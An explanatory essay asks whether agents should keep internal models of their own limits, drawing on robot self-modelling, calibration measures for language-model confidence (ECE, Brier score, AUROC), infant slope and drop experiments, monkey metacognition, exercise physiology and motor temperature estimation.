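# Should agents maintain internal models of their own physical and computational limits?

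## What it means for an agent to model its own limits

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an octopus, a warehouse robot, or a program that writes and runs code. Every agent has limits. A robot arm can lift only so much before its motors overheat, and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) cannot reliably answer questions about events after its training. Some agents also contain information about their limits. A self-model is an agent's internal representation of its own body, state or abilities, which the agent can use to predict what it can do.

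The case for building self-models into machines rests largely on safety. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) write in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that an agent has to know when not to act if its failures have serious consequences. A robot that can tell its battery will not last the round trip can stay in its dock. This is an example of halting, which means stopping or declining to start. A coding agent that can tell a database change is beyond its abilities can defer to an engineer before it deletes anything. Deferring means handing the task or decision to a person or a more capable system.

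Self-knowledge may not be the best route to this kind of caution. Engineers can also impose external limits, which don't rely on the agent's own judgement, such as a cap on a motor's force or on the money a program may spend. A cap works even when the agent is badly wrong about itself. Self-knowledge can also be misused. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict which cyberattacks it would fail at is more useful to an attacker, because failed attempts can lead to detection. So whether agents should maintain models of their own limits depends on how accurate those models are and on what happens once a model predicts failure.

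### Sensing and modelling a body

Much of the vocabulary comes from physiology. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as its temperature, energy or pain. According to *Immunoception*, a review of how the brain tracks the immune system, the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the word "interoceptive" in 1906 to distinguish these senses from those that sense the outside world. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* lists mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from sources such as blood vessels, bone and body fluids. Proprioception is the sensing of the position and movement of one's own body parts, which lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut.

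*Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?* collects definitions of interoception, some of which include proprioception. Keeping the two separate suits machines better, because the hardware differs. Thermometers, battery gauges and wear counters give a robot something like interoception. In *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, Hoffmann (2020) likens a robot's joint angles to proprioception.

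An agent needs more than readings to guide its movement. It can use a body schema, a continually updated model of its body's shape and position. *Revisiting the Body-Schema Concept in the Context of Whole-Body Postural-Focal Dynamics* (Morasso, Casadio and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to the English neurologist Henry Head, who used it for a mostly unconscious running summary of proprioceptive signals. Body image, the more conscious counterpart, is what a person perceives, believes and feels about their own body. *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self* (Hoffmann, Lanillos and colleagues, 2020) calls both terms umbrella notions for a range of observed phenomena. Neither term refers to a known brain mechanism.

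An agent needs two sorts of information about its body, which Hoffmann separates by how fast they change. Limb length is a long-term fact, while posture is a state that the agent has to keep updating. The same split applies to most limits. A robot can't determine from its current charge whether it can climb the next flight of stairs unless it also represents how much energy the climb uses.

Morasso and colleagues explain how a body schema might yield a forecast, building on neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's theory that the motor system also provides information about which actions are feasible. The main component is a forward model, which takes a motor command and predicts the resulting movement and sensations. (An inverse model runs the other way, from a desired result to the command that would produce it.) When a person moves, a copy of the command goes to the forward model, and the brain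 compares the predicted sensations with the actual ones. The mismatch shows how well the action went. If the person only imagines the movement, the same simulation can indicate whether an attempt would work. Morasso and colleagues caution that prediction becomes unreliable in unstable tasks, and they consider it virtually impossible to predict the full dynamics of a whole body carrying an unknown load.

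Roboticists have adopted the idea largely unchanged. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) defines self-modelling as the process by which an animal or machine learns a predictive model of its own dynamics. The agent can then test behaviours internally without having to perform them physically.

### Limits of ability and limits of permission

A capability limit is the boundary between what an agent can and cannot do reliably. Few limits are sharp. A robot may lift a heavy box seven times in ten, so a useful self-model will often give a probability instead of a yes or no.

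An agent's physical limits include how far it can reach, how much force it can apply, how hot it can run, how much energy it has left and what damage it has taken. Its computational limits include what it knows, which skills it has, how much it can hold in memory, and how much time and processing a task would take. The two kinds interact. Heavy computation drains a drone's battery, and slow computation can make a car brake too late. They also differ in how easily an agent can sense them. A cheap gauge can measure a battery's charge, but no comparable instrument measures what a program does not know.

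An agent's limits of permission are separate from its limits of ability. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts language models' refusals into 16 categories under the two headings of its title. The "cannot" categories include missing channels (a text-only model cannot draw), missing skills and missing information, as when a user asks for a bug fix without supplying the code. They also include requests that make no sense, though these arguably reflect a limit of the request rather than of the model. The "should not" categories cover reasons such as illegality, privacy and a developer's instructions. A single request can fall under both headings. For example, a text-only model cannot make an obscene picture, and most content policies would not allow it to.

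The difference between ability and permission matters because they change for different reasons. An agent's abilities change when a gear wears down or a model is trained further, while its permissions change when somebody changes a rule. Trying a task can show whether an agent is able to do it, but not whether it is allowed to. So even a perfect model of its own abilities would not stop an agent from doing harmful things it does well.

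### Five links between a self-model and a safer outcome

A self-model makes an agent safer only if a whole chain of steps holds:

1. The agent senses its own state.
2. It predicts from that state whether it will succeed.
3. It compares the prediction with what is at stake.
4. It chooses to stop or defer if the risk is too high.
5. It reaches a safe fallback state, meaning the condition it goes into when it stops, such as a parked car or a seated robot.

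The benefit is lost if any of the five links breaks. If each link holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five hold only about 59% of the time.

Sensing can fail without the agent detecting it. If a temperature sensor has come loose from a motor, the robot will base its forecasts on the wrong temperature. Prediction can fail even when the reasoning that follows it is sound. Barkan and colleagues found that every language model they tested made roughly rational decisions given its own estimate of success, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor.

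Comparing the estimate with the stakes requires information from outside the self-model. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that automated vehicles need an explicit representation of their own condition, but that it can properly inform decisions only when considered alongside the situation, including the vehicle's goals. A camera with a clear range of 50 metres may be adequate in a car park but not on a motorway. The choice to stop can also fail because nothing connects the estimate to the action. For example, a program can write "30% likely to succeed" in a log file and carry on. Deciding where to set the threshold for stopping is a separate problem.

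Road vehicles often have difficulty reaching a safe fallback state. The industry calls this state the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, a standard on driving automation. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes the fallback as beginning when the system determines that it cannot operate safely within its operational design domain, the conditions that engineers designed it for. The car typically slows, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. This procedure assumes that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle, but neither is always true. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that simply stopping may not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

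In the worst case that *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers, the operator who takes over must either leave the car in an unacceptable place or move it at an unacceptable risk. One remedy it suggests is to keep the car out of areas where it could not stop acceptably, even if it can drive well there. On that view, the decision to set out has to take into account how acceptably the car could stop if something went wrong.

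### Measuring whether an agent knows its limits

Prediction is the link that researchers can measure most directly. They ask an agent for its in-advance confidence, the probability of success it states before attempting a task, and then record whether it succeeds. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks to which the agent gives 70% should succeed. They should also show discrimination, meaning that the agent gives higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

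Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, will succeed at 40 of them, and estimates its chance of success on each. A constant agent answers 40% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. An inflated agent answers 90% for each of the 40 successes and 80% for each of the 60 failures. It ranks every success above every failure but is badly overconfident. An ideal agent would answer 100% for the successes and 0% for the failures.

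| | Constant agent | Inflated agent | Ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Overconfidence is average predicted success minus actual success, here 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44. Real gaps can be larger. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of a set of programming tasks, while the same model, reviewing the finished work, estimated an average 77% chance of success.

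Expected calibration error, or ECE, catches errors that cancel out in the average. The usual recipe, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

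where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. For the inflated agent, the bin at 90% has a gap of 0.1 and the bin at 80% has a gap of 0.8, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p and its outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. For the constant agent it comes to 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

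AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, of one success and one failure drawn at random, the success received the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with ties counting as half a win, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

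Each measure can mislead when used alone. ECE gives the constant agent and the ideal agent the same perfect score, a flaw that *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If the 80% and 90% answers share a bin, the inflated agent's ECE drops from 0.52 to 0.44, and *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) cites cases in which the number of bins changed which of two models was judged better calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. In the example, it favours the constant agent, which cannot tell one task from another.

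Suppose each success earns $1, each failure loses $1, and an agent accepts any task it rates above 50%. The constant agent declines everything and earns nothing, the inflated agent accepts everything and loses $20, and the ideal agent earns $40. Anyone with a record of the inflated agent's past results could raise the threshold to 85% and earn the full $40. No threshold helps with the constant agent, because it rates every task the same. So an outsider with enough data on outcomes can often correct poor calibration, but can't do the same for an agent whose ratings don't distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

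Kaddour and colleagues saw this with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. A standard rescaling of its verdicts on finished work cut their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But their AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing, and no rescaling that preserves the verdicts' order can raise it.

None of these measures accounts for the stakes. Subramani and colleagues imagine an estimator that assigns 75% confidence to every correct output and 25% to every incorrect one. Its ECE is 0.25 regardless of who uses it. It works perfectly for a user who needs more than 50% confidence before trusting an output, but a user who needs more than 90% would never trust any output.

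### Explicit and implicit self-models

In an explicit self-model, identifiable parts of the model correspond to identifiable parts of the agent. Hoffmann uses the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, as an example. Its body model describes each link between joints with two lengths and two angles, and an engineer can look up the number for the length of the left forearm. Software combines these numbers with the current joint angles to calculate where the hand is.

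An agent can learn an explicit model of itself instead of getting one from an engineer. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm learn such a model from camera images of its random movements. Given a point in space and a set of joint angles, the model predicts whether the arm would occupy that point. A planner can therefore check a movement for collisions before the arm makes it, and people can view the learned body shape on a screen.

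Other agents stay within their limits without any clear internal representation of them. The standard example is the octopus, which seems to reach for something by forming a bend in an arm, aiming the base of the arm at the target, sending the bend outward, and stopping when the suckers touch. It may not know how long its arm is, and Hoffmann (2022), in *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, notes that researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system. Similarly, a neural network that has learned to grasp by trial and error may leave distant objects alone because such attempts failed in training, without storing a figure for its reach. Humans fall somewhere between these agents and those that clearly represent their limits.

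Language models are a borderline case of self-modeling. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether its forecasts were correct. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so the model contained information about its likely failures that its answers used poorly. An outside monitor could act on that information, but if the agent cannot, it is a self-model only in a weak sense.

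Explicit models go out of date. If a robot's arm gets bent, its factory-supplied model no longer matches it. Hoffmann therefore favours using the body directly wherever possible, since the body is always current. He takes this argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who made it about models of the world. Hoffmann also concedes that without a model, engineers can give only limited guarantees of performance. That is a serious drawback for safety. An agent can query an explicit model about an action it has never tried, and an inspector can check the model for errors beforehand. An implicit limit allows neither, and it may not hold in situations unlike those in which the agent learned it. It can still be enough to stop an agent in time, as when infants refuse to crawl down a slope that is too steep for them.

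## How infants and animals learn when to stop

Infants have to learn which slopes are too steep for them. In their first weeks of crawling, they go headlong down steep slopes and fall. After weeks of practice, they crawl down the slopes they can manage and slide down or avoid the others. Infants can't explain what they know about their own abilities, so experimenters infer it from what the infants try. An infant at the top of a slope can refuse to go down, so these experiments are a fair test of whether knowing one's limits leads an agent to stop. In some versions, the infant can also follow its mother's advice, which is a simple form of deferring.

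### How researchers measure an infant's limit

The classic experiment is the visual cliff, in which a sheet of safety glass covers a drop and researchers watch whether an infant crawls out over it. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out several weaknesses. Every infant faces the same depth, but the highest drop that 12-month-old crawlers can manage ranges from 6 to 23 cm. Infants also feel that the glass is solid and quickly learn that it will hold them, so researchers get only one useful trial from each.

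Karen Adolph's laboratory at New York University tests infants without the glass, on a real slope or drop, while an experimenter walks alongside to catch them. Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008), in *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, used a carpeted walkway whose middle section tilts from 0° to 50° in steps of 2°. They found each infant's limit with a staircase procedure that starts at an easy 4°. After a success, the experimenter makes the slope 6° steeper, and after two unsuccessful trials in a row, 4° shallower. The procedure ends at the infant's borderline slope, the steepest one the infant gets down safely at least two times out of three. The infant must also fail or refuse at least two times out of three on each of the next three steeper settings.

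This took about 33 trials per infant. Borderline slopes ranged from 10° to 34° for crawlers and from 4° to 24° for infants who had recently started walking. A 20° slope was therefore easy for some infants and impossible for others, so the researchers would have learned little about anyone's judgement by testing every infant on the same slope.

The procedure counts a refusal as a failure, so an infant who turns down a slope it could have managed ends up with too low a limit. The adults tried to prevent this by cheering and offering toys and dry cereal. Still, 65% of the crawlers occasionally got down slopes 2° to 6° steeper than their measured limit, compared with 36% of the walkers, so the crawlers' limits were probably a little too low. But no infant ever succeeded at 10° above the limit, so the slopes that the researchers treated as risky were too steep.

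### Crawlers refuse and new walkers fall

The 2008 experiment compared 26 crawlers with 25 new walkers. All were about 12 months old, and both groups had a little over three months of crawling experience, but the walkers had been walking for only 1.3 months on average. On slopes 10° beyond their limit, crawlers set off on 15% of trials and walkers on 75%. At 50°, the steepest setting, crawlers set off on 2% of trials and walkers on 58%.

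Infants behaved in much the same way at sheer drops. Kari Kretch and Adolph tested about 50 infants on a platform with an adjustable drop of up to 90 cm, taller than a standing infant. According to Karasik and colleagues, experienced crawlers and experienced 18-month-old walkers always went over the safe drops and refused the risky ones, even while adults tempted them with toys and snacks. Novice walkers stepped off the 90 cm edge on half their trials.

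The evidence is against the idea that the novices simply expected the experimenter to catch them. Infants whom researchers tested repeatedly over several months became more cautious. Crawlers refused even though the experimenter stood beside them too. Walkers also seem to mind falling, since they show distress after frequent falls.

The novice walkers had known how to judge a slope only weeks earlier, when they were crawling. In a 1997 study, Adolph followed infants through both stages and found that they had to learn their limits again after they began to walk. Some of them faced the same 36° slope several times in a row, and they avoided it when crawling but fell when walking. In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) found the same pattern between sitting and crawling. Nine-month-olds who had been sitting up for some time but had only recently begun to crawl would not reach across a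 risky gap while sitting, but fell in when they approached one on hands and knees.

*Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, gives the researchers' conclusion that infants learn to perceive the limits of their ability to crawl or to walk. In this report's terms, an infant has a separate self-model for each skill. The results seem to count against the long-standing view that crawling makes infants wary of heights in general. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* defends a version of that view, in which this wariness is absent when infants first begin to crawl and develops as they gain experience of moving around. But an infant who feared heights in general should avoid a drop in any posture, and the infants in these studies did not. Kretch and Adolph also saw experienced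 walkers back or scoot down drops that they would not walk down, which would be odd if they were afraid of the edge.

Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) question whether the separation is complete. In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, they tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers at a 75 cm drop. The infants wore a slack safety harness, and nobody stayed close beside them. Each infant faced the drop only once, because in real life a single fall can cause serious harm. Similar shares of the two groups fell, 31% of crawlers and 36% of walkers. If walkers had to learn about drops from scratch, those who avoided the edge should have been walking for longer than those who fell, but both had been walking for an average of 1.86 months. Age and earlier crawling experience predicted avoidance better. Burnay and colleagues conclude that crawling teaches infants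 something general about drops, which new walkers only have to recalibrate to their new abilities.

The evidence for this transfer is modest. Holding age constant, each extra month of crawling multiplied the odds of avoiding the drop by an estimated 1.46, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.87 to 2.42, includes no effect. The study also compared different infants instead of following the same ones as they learned to walk. Some knowledge may well carry over from crawling, but not enough to protect a new walker reliably, since the infants who crawled cautiously on a slope walked recklessly on the same one.

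A new skill is dangerous because children acquire it before they learn its limits. The walkers now moved differently, so different slopes were safe for them, even though their eyesight and general knowledge of slopes had not got worse. Adolph concluded that parents should take special care when a child has just acquired a new ability.

### When infants take advice

An infant that can't tell whether a slope is safe could let its mother decide, but this is sensible only if the infant can recognise its own uncertainty. The best-known experiment on the subject used a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 cm, which the experimenters chose as an ambiguous depth. When mothers on the far side made a happy face, 74% of 12-month-old crawlers crossed, and when mothers made a fearful face, none did. Karasik and colleagues object that a real drop of that size is plainly too big for most crawlers of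 that age, so the result is weak evidence of how infants behave when they are unsure.

In *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (2008), Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues tested 18-month-olds, who were experienced walkers, on slopes below, at and above each child's own limit. Mothers encouraged the child on some trials and discouraged it on others. The children walked down safe slopes and refused risky ones whatever their mothers did. The advice mattered only at the borderline slope, where the children were unsure of their own ability. There they walked when their mothers encouraged them and held back when their mothers discouraged them.

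Karasik and colleagues repeated the experiment at an adjustable drop with 30 infants. They first used a staircase procedure of about 44 trials to find the highest drop each infant could descend. Then they tested each infant at 1 cm, at 6 cm below its limit, at the limit, at 6 cm above it, and at 90 cm. The mothers could use any words, gestures and expressions, but no toys or food, and they had to ignore the size of the drop when giving advice.

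| Group | Infants | Average experience in that posture | Average limit (range) | Drops at which advice changed what infants tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers, 12 months | 11 | 4.3 months | 12 cm (6–22) | Below the limit and at the limit |
| Novice walkers, 12 months | 10 | 1.4 months | 5.4 cm (1–10) | At the limit and at 90 cm |
| Experienced walkers, 18 months | 9 | 5.4 months | 16.1 cm (2–28) | At the limit only |

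The experienced walkers again followed their mothers' advice only on drops at the limit of their ability. The crawlers were less precise but erred on the side of caution, as their mothers could also talk them out of drops they could manage. Both groups rarely attempted the risky drops, even when their mothers urged them on.

The novice walkers used advice inconsistently. They tried to walk off the 90 cm edge on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers discouraged them. At 6 cm above their limit, discouragement didn't help. They attempted that drop on 55% of trials when encouraged and 64% when discouraged, a difference too small to mean much with ten infants and one or two trials each. Warnings are most valuable to children who can't judge the drop themselves, but these children often ignored them.

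Infants in all three groups took notice of their mothers, waiting almost twice as long at the edge when their mothers discouraged them. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the novices did not recognise that they didn't know what to do. If they had known they were unsure, they should have relied on their mothers at every height. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on an agent to ask for help when a task is beyond its ability, because a lack of experience can make the agent bad at both the task and judging its chances.

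The infants also differed in what they did instead of walking or crawling. The 18-month-olds could refuse to walk and still reach their mothers. On nearly half of all trials they sat and scooted or backed down feet first, although their mothers never suggested another way down. When their mothers encouraged them at a risky drop, they usually used one of these safer methods, and when their mothers discouraged them, they more often stayed put. Novice walkers used other methods on only 11% of trials and almost never went back to crawling, although they had been good crawlers weeks before.

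Adolph, Karasik and Tamis-LeMonda (2010), in *Using social information to guide action*, used shoes with slippery Teflon soles to make 18-month-olds far worse at walking down slopes than they were barefoot or in ordinary crepe soles. Slopes that had been safe became uncertain, and the infants now relied on their mothers' advice on shallow slopes and even on flat ground, where they would not have needed it in ordinary shoes.

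These infants adjusted within one session, while new walkers need weeks. The slippery shoes altered a skill the infants already had, and the infants could presumably feel their feet slide from the first step. New walkers had no comparable experience to adjust. Feeling out a slope also seems to help infants judge it. In the 2008 slope experiment, infants avoided the slope or slid down it on 65% of trials in which they first rubbed it with a hand or foot or rocked at its edge, but on only 26% of trials without touching. Part of that gap may arise because infants touch the steeper slopes more often.

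### Animals that can decline a test

The limits in these experiments were physical. Animals also have limits of memory and perception. To find out whether animals know these limits, researchers let them decline a test. Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking is called metacognition.

In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture, made them wait, and then had them pick it out from several others. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test, and on others they could skip it for a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys' memory got worse with longer waits, and that they declined the test after long waits. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* adds that they were right more often when they chose to take the test than when they had to.

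The second result is more informative. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on half of all trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. It will get 62.5% of the tests it takes right if it has to take them all or declines some at random, but 100% if it declines whenever it has forgotten. A higher score on chosen tests therefore means that the monkey's choices carried some information about whether it would succeed, so this comparison measures discrimination without using stated probabilities.

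Monkeys can also judge more complicated memories. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images in sequence and then had to choose which of two had come first. They made more mistakes when the two images had appeared close together in the sequence, and they were more likely to decline those tests.

But a monkey could behave this way without examining its memory. Long waits and hard comparisons lead to fewer rewards, so the animal could learn to take the safe option whenever it meets them. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argues that simple reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats whatever has been rewarded, explains why monkeys avoid the hardest trials of a perception test. Other learning models can also reproduce both patterns in Hampton's experiment without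 self-monitoring.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews several attempts to rule this out. Some researchers withheld rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the animal could not easily connect an outcome with a particular picture. Others moved monkeys to new tasks, and the monkeys kept using the way out appropriately. One team disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and the monkey still used the way out properly even though nothing on the screen marked those trials as harder. When other teams disrupted a region at the front of the brain, monkeys became worse at judging their answers, but the answers were as accurate as before.

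Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple association can't fully explain these results in great apes and some macaques. The disruption experiments are the best evidence for this, because they separate knowing an answer from judging whether one knows it. Even so, the monkeys might act on their uncertainty without being aware of it. This hardly matters for safety, since an animal that reliably declines tests it would fail behaves well either way. Whether association explains the behavior matters more, because a habit tied to particular pictures or waiting times might not help in a new situation.

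A real internal signal can be misleading too. In one experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, rhesus monkeys' confidence varied with the contrast of the images, although contrast did not affect how often the monkeys were right. They seem to have judged their memory partly by how clear the picture looked, and people make similar mistakes.

Some animals can apparently sense, to some degree, when they are likely to fail, but they rarely act on it. Capuchin monkeys seldom chose the "uncertain" option in a difficult perception test, even when wrong answers brought penalties. They used it more when researchers changed the rewards, though still not often. Capuchins tolerate risk well, so they may have sensed that a trial was hard and taken it anyway. In another experiment, capuchins took a computer test in one place and collected any reward in another. Their movements before they learned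 the result suggested that they had some sense of whether they had been right. How often an animal opts out therefore depends on both how well it predicts failure and how much it minds failing.

Apes sometimes look for information they lack. If an ape sees a researcher hide food in one of several tubes, it usually reaches straight for the right one. If a screen blocks its view, it is more likely to bend down and look through the tubes first. When researchers made looking harder, apes cut back on unnecessary looks but kept checking when they needed to. Capuchins cut back on necessary looks too. An agent that doesn't know whether it can do something may do better to gather information than to stop.

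### Does the brain slow the body to protect it?

Infants and monkeys in these experiments decide before they start, but runners and cyclists decide repeatedly during a long effort whether to slow down or stop. The central governor model, developed by the South African physiologist Tim Noakes and his colleagues, explains these decisions as self-protection. It holds that a mechanism in the central nervous system monitors the body's energy needs and condition, and limits exertion before the body comes to serious harm. It might, for instance, reduce effort before the heart muscle runs short of blood. If the model is right, the human body contains something close to a self-model that forecasts damage and acts to prevent it.

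Inzlicht and Marcora (2016), in *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little*, think that the model fails. They were responding to psychologists who had extended it from physical to mental fatigue. Their first objection is that a system that guards against death or torn muscles should not be so easy to override. People who have exercised to exhaustion can do more if they are sufficiently motivated, and in one experiment, pictures of smiling faces shown too briefly to notice kept people exercising for longer. Inzlicht and Marcora contrast the proposed system with sweating, which a hot person cannot stop, however motivated they are.

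Their second objection is that thinking uses very little extra energy. One estimate for a demanding mental task is at most 0.2 calories, so a governor would have almost nothing to conserve. They also argue that the model has become impossible to test. Its early version ruled out conscious override. When experiments showed that people could override fatigue, supporters added motivation as an input. In a later version, potentially everything can affect athletic performance, so no result could contradict it.

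Inzlicht and Marcora favour a theory in which people consciously decide how hard to try, based mainly on how hard the task feels and how much effort they are willing to make. Marcora has worked on that theory, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the first objection is strong against any governor that enforces a fixed limit, though weaker against one that keeps a wide safety margin, because people could push into the margin without much harm. But allowing for such a margin makes the model less useful for predicting when anyone will stop.

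Marino (2026), in *Perspective*, continues the argument by defending anticipatory regulation, a related model that he proposed two decades earlier. He argues that athletes respond to how fast they are heating up. They set a pace from experience and knowing how far they have to go, then keep adjusting it to signals from the body. A simple alternative is that people stop when their core temperature reaches a critical level of around 40 °C. In one study, cyclists who chose their own pace produced less power at 35 °C than at 15 °C, and the electrical activity of a thigh muscle fell too, although their core temperatures were similar for most of the ride. They seem to have eased off before they were dangerously hot.

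Critics explain the same slowdown without a forecast. Heat reduces the amount of blood the heart can pump and makes exercise feel harder, which could be enough to slow a cyclist down. Marino accepts that the findings fit his model but do not prove it. He adds a possible source for the signals, a family of proteins called TRP channels that respond to temperature in nerves and other tissues. Much of the evidence about their role in muscle comes from rodents and isolated cells, and Marino calls their moment-to-moment effect on human pacing an open question.

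One difficult case for Marino's model is an athlete who was not used to heat, started a desert time trial too fast, and slowed dramatically only after reaching a core temperature above 41 °C. Marino attributes this to feedback that arrived late and then produced a large correction. This is a reasonable account of a control system, but it comes close to the problem that Inzlicht and Marcora identified, because the model is consistent with both a steady slowdown and a sudden collapse. To test the model, researchers would have to predict which athletes will slow early and which will collapse.

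The central governor is currently a poor precedent for building self-protection into machines. People often slow down before they are injured, but physiologists disagree about whether a forecast of bodily harm is the reason. The debate still distinguishes two designs an engineer could use. A fixed temperature limit is easy to check but acts late. Tracking the rate of heating allows an earlier, gentler response, but it depends on a good forecast.

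### People who lack the signal

The need for a protective signal is clearer in people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition that leaves them unable to feel pain from birth. In some of them, mutations disable a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need to send signals. Young children with the condition bite their tongues and lips, rest their hands on hot surfaces, and walk on broken bones. Repeated unnoticed injuries can destroy their joints.

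Many of these people have normal intelligence and can learn that fire burns and that falls break bones. Parents teach them to check their skin for wounds and to look out for swelling. Such rules help, but a person has to remember them, whereas pain interrupts whatever the person is doing. General knowledge of danger is evidently a poor substitute for continuously sensing one's own state. Pain signals damage and also makes it very unpleasant to carry on. People with the condition lack both from birth, so the condition can't show which of the two protects people.

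A person with anosognosia is unaware of a serious impairment. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term in 1914 for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. The usual cause is a stroke in the right half of the brain, which paralyses the left arm and leg. A patient asked to raise the left arm may insist that it has gone up while it lies still on the bed. Some patients try to stand and fall. Awareness often returns within days or weeks.

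One explanation is that when the patient intends to move, the forward model predicts a moving arm, and the damaged brain fails to register that no movement followed, so the patient mistakes the predicted movement for a real one. Other proposed explanations are lost sensation, inattention to the left side of space, and trouble revising beliefs. Strokes often cause several of these problems together, so it is hard to tell which is responsible in a given patient.

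Patients' behavior can also contradict what they say about their paralysis. Some deny it but avoid tasks that need two hands, while others admit it and attempt such tasks anyway. An examiner who relied only on their answers would misjudge both groups. A machine's reports about its own abilities may mislead in the same way, which is a reason to record when it stops as well as what it reports.

Neither condition shows that a machine needs pain, or awareness of any kind. A simple switch can cut power to an overheating motor without anything like discomfort. Engineers can also disable a robot's sensor while leaving its stopping rule intact, or do the reverse, and measure the effect of each. Illness and injury rarely allow this in people. Anosognosia does show that an agent can keep a confident and badly outdated model of its own body despite clear evidence against it. A robot could make the same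 mistake if its software gave more weight to its predicted arm position than to its sensor readings.

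## Robots that track heat, energy and wear

Engineers have long used a machine's readings of its own heat, charge and wear to maintain it. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of aerospace, where "prognostics and health management" covers faults, bent parts and metal fatigue. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) counts such readings as interoceptive only if they affect the choice of action, and calls the rest passive telemetry.

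Heat often stops a robot before anything else does. The heat generated in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heating. According to *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), a standard Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot about the size of a dog, shuts down from overheating after about two hours of walking at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room, with charge left in its battery. A Go2 that tracked only its battery would therefore overestimate how far it could walk.

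### Estimating a temperature that no sensor can reach

A motor's thermometer usually sits on the housing, but the part most at risk is the core, where current flows through the windings. In *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (2024, first appeared in 2020), Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues estimate the core temperature instead. Their humanoid robot, Musashi, has many motors that act as muscles by winding wires around pulleys, and little room for cooling equipment.

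Their model treats the motor as two lumps of material. Current heats the core, the core passes heat to the housing, and the housing loses heat to the air:

C₁ × (rate of change of T_core) = K f² − (T_core − T_housing) / R₁

C₂ × (rate of change of T_housing) = (T_core − T_housing) / R₁ − (T_housing − T_air) / R₂

f is the tension in the wire, which is proportional to the current, and K f² is the heat it produces. C₁ and C₂ are the heat capacities of the core and housing, and R₁ and R₂ are the resistances to heat flow at each boundary. The robot measures the tension and the housing temperature, and updates its estimate of the core temperature 50 times a second.

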